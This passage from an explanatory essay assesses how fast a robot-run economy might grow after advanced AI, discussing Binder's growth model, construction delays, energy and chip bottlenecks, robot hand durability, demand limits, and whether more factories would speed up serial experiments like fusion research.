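Metals would do little to limit growth. The average copper ore has fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to about 0.5%, and poorer ore takes more digging and crushing, but aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. Oil is a bigger problem, because building four times today's stock of factories and machines would use up most of what is left. With solar power and four hours of battery storage, at the costs expected for 2030, the growth rate with everything reinvested drops from 0.79 to 0.45. Even 0.45 is optimistic, because four hours of storage won't power a factory through the night and the model leaves out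 extra power lines and backup plants.

Consumption makes the most difference, and nobody knows how much people would choose to consume. The last row comes from a standard economic model of saving, and Binder offers its parameter values only as an illustration.

All of these results assume that industry keeps its present methods. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers how industry could adapt to cheap robot labour. Firms could do without offices, use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and return to older methods that needed more workers but less machinery. For instance, a steel mill from 1947 might suit a robot economy better than a modern mill. These changes could shorten the doubling time to between four and eight months. But the same analysis suggests that AI could close only about a third of the productivity gap between good and bad factories, so the threefold gain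 from better organisation in Forethought's first stage looks too high.

Construction delays matter more as growth gets faster. In a simple version of the model, the growth rate is

g = λ × e^(−gτ)

where λ is the growth rate without any delay and τ is the delay in years. With λ = 0.8 and a delay of half a year, g is about 0.59. If machines become ten times as productive, so that λ = 8, g rises only to 2.4. Growth is then four times as fast, not ten times. As in a research project where AI speeds up only the thinking, the part that doesn't get faster takes up more and more of the time.

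Some of these delays come from physical and chemical processes. Concrete has to harden, furnace linings have to cure, and a new chip factory needs time to reduce its share of faulty chips. Robots could work round the clock and start many buildings at once, but they would still have to wait for these processes to finish.

### The first doubling

Today's economy is far from the mix of production that would grow fastest, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how long it would take to switch to that mix while people keep at least their present standard of living.

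Machinery and metal production could double within months, because they are small now compared with what growth would require. Energy would grow the slowest of the important industries, because it is already large and power plants need a lot of equipment for the energy they produce. If the economy reinvests half of its output and new equipment takes six months to become productive, energy output doubles after 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later. Dismantling existing buildings for parts would save a few months at most.

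If factories run day and night, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year. This roughly matches the optimistic end of Denain and Rivière's forecast, in which yearly output reaches 5 to 15 million about three years after demand takes off, although the two calculations use very different methods.

The model makes optimistic assumptions about everything that isn't physical. It assumes that a single planner always invests in the right industry, and it leaves out delays from licensing and the years that American projects now wait for transformers and grid connections. Binder accepts that regulation will slow things down, but expects any country that forbids robots to fall behind one that allows them. That is a reason to expect someone to build such an economy, but not to expect it within four years.

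### How well does the argument hold up?

In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about his calculation. A forum user who reposted the interview thought the work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. This seems right, because the growth rates apply to an economy that already has robots able to do almost all of its physical work, and the model doesn't include the research needed to produce them.

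Binder gives reasons to think this research would be fairly easy. An AI that could do every remote job would have to be good at controlling things in real time and predicting how objects move, so it should be able to run a robot. People have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the 1940s. Some amputees farm and weld with a simple split hook, which has no sense of touch. Excavators, cranes and factory arms, which don't need humanlike hands, would also do much of the work in a fast-growing economy.

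Where hands are necessary, the argument for fast multiplication depends on how long they last. Binder's $30,000 robot does about $260,000 worth of work a year and pays for itself in six weeks. Two $6,500 hands that each last about a month would add about $142,000 a year and lengthen the payback time to about 13 weeks, which is well within what the argument allows. But if heavy loads cut the life of the hands to a tenth, replacing them would cost far more than the robot earns. In that case, engineers would first have to make the hands more durable, using physical tests and without the help of millions of robots.

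Critics have also pointed to computer chips, because every robot needs a computer to control it and advanced chip factories are among the hardest to build. The model assumes that a server and its share of a data centre, at $425,000, can replace about 130 workers. The figure of 130 comes from a 2020 estimate by Joseph Carlsmith of the computing power needed to match a human brain. He considered values up to a hundred times higher plausible, and at the top of that range the same server would replace little more than one worker.

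Binder replies that chips and robots are such a small part of total output that even a tenfold rise in their cost would have little effect, though in his tables it lengthens the doubling time from 10.6 to 18 months. But production of something cheap can still be hard to expand. Reducers are also a small part of the economy, and a shortage of them could hold up every humanoid factory in the world. The model of the changeover has only 71 industries, so it groups advanced chips with other electronics and could miss a shortage of this kind. Older types of chip might be good enough for many robots, which would make a shortage of advanced chips less serious.

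Slow construction affects growth in the model less than one might expect, because builders use materials gradually and the average delay is about half the construction time. Even if every building took four years to finish, the doubling time would be around 17 months, provided that the economy reinvested everything. Slow construction does more harm at the beginning, when there are few robots and the first new factories aren't ready.

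Demand could also limit growth, because an economy that doubles every year would soon make more cars than anyone could want. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or a little over three doublings. Ordinary demand could therefore support the first few years of rapid growth, but not a long series of doublings. Beyond that, he expects countries and companies to keep investing to stay ahead of their rivals. Growth could stall much earlier if factories made more than customers would pay for, as has happened with solar panels, although a government in an arms race might keep building anyway.

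A very capable AI might learn ten times as much from each robot it builds as human engineers do, but people also disagree about how this would affect costs. Some expect costs to fall more steeply with each doubling of the total number of robots built. Others expect a single gain, with costs reaching a given level after a tenth as many robots, a little over three doublings earlier, and then falling at the usual rate. Either would bring cheap robots sooner, but some faults appear only after long use. A million robots can reveal within a month a fault that appears after 500 hours of work, but not one that appears after five years.

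Lastly, a few tasks might be hard to automate. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers from the other nineteen could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This is a good argument over a decade, but in the short run many of those workers would need training, and the remaining task might require a skill that few of them have.

### Would more factories shorten serial experiments?

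Robots could speed up experiments in which most of the time is spent building equipment. Suppose a team developing a new machine needs six prototypes, each based on the results of the last. Each takes 18 months to build and six to test, so the programme takes 12 years. If robots cut the building time to three months per prototype, the programme would take four and a half years, a speed-up of about 2.7 times. Even if building took no time, the tests would still take three years, so the speed-up could not exceed 4 times.

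Forethought also suggests that some technologies might not advance faster until after an industrial explosion has begun, because their experiments need large facilities. Fusion is an obvious candidate. A world with millions of robots could test many experimental reactors of different designs at the same time. It could also build dozens of sources for testing wall materials, so that alloys could be tested without a queue.

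Extra factories can't shorten a slow test such as the 250-day battery trial. They would only let researchers test more designs at once, or run a few possible follow-up tests before the result is known.

A robot economy could also avoid some of this research. It could get more energy without fusion by building more of the solar panels, batteries and fission reactors that already work. If the model of the changeover is right, and a seven-year test of a fusion wall material began on the day robots could do all physical work, the energy supply would have quadrupled before the test ended.
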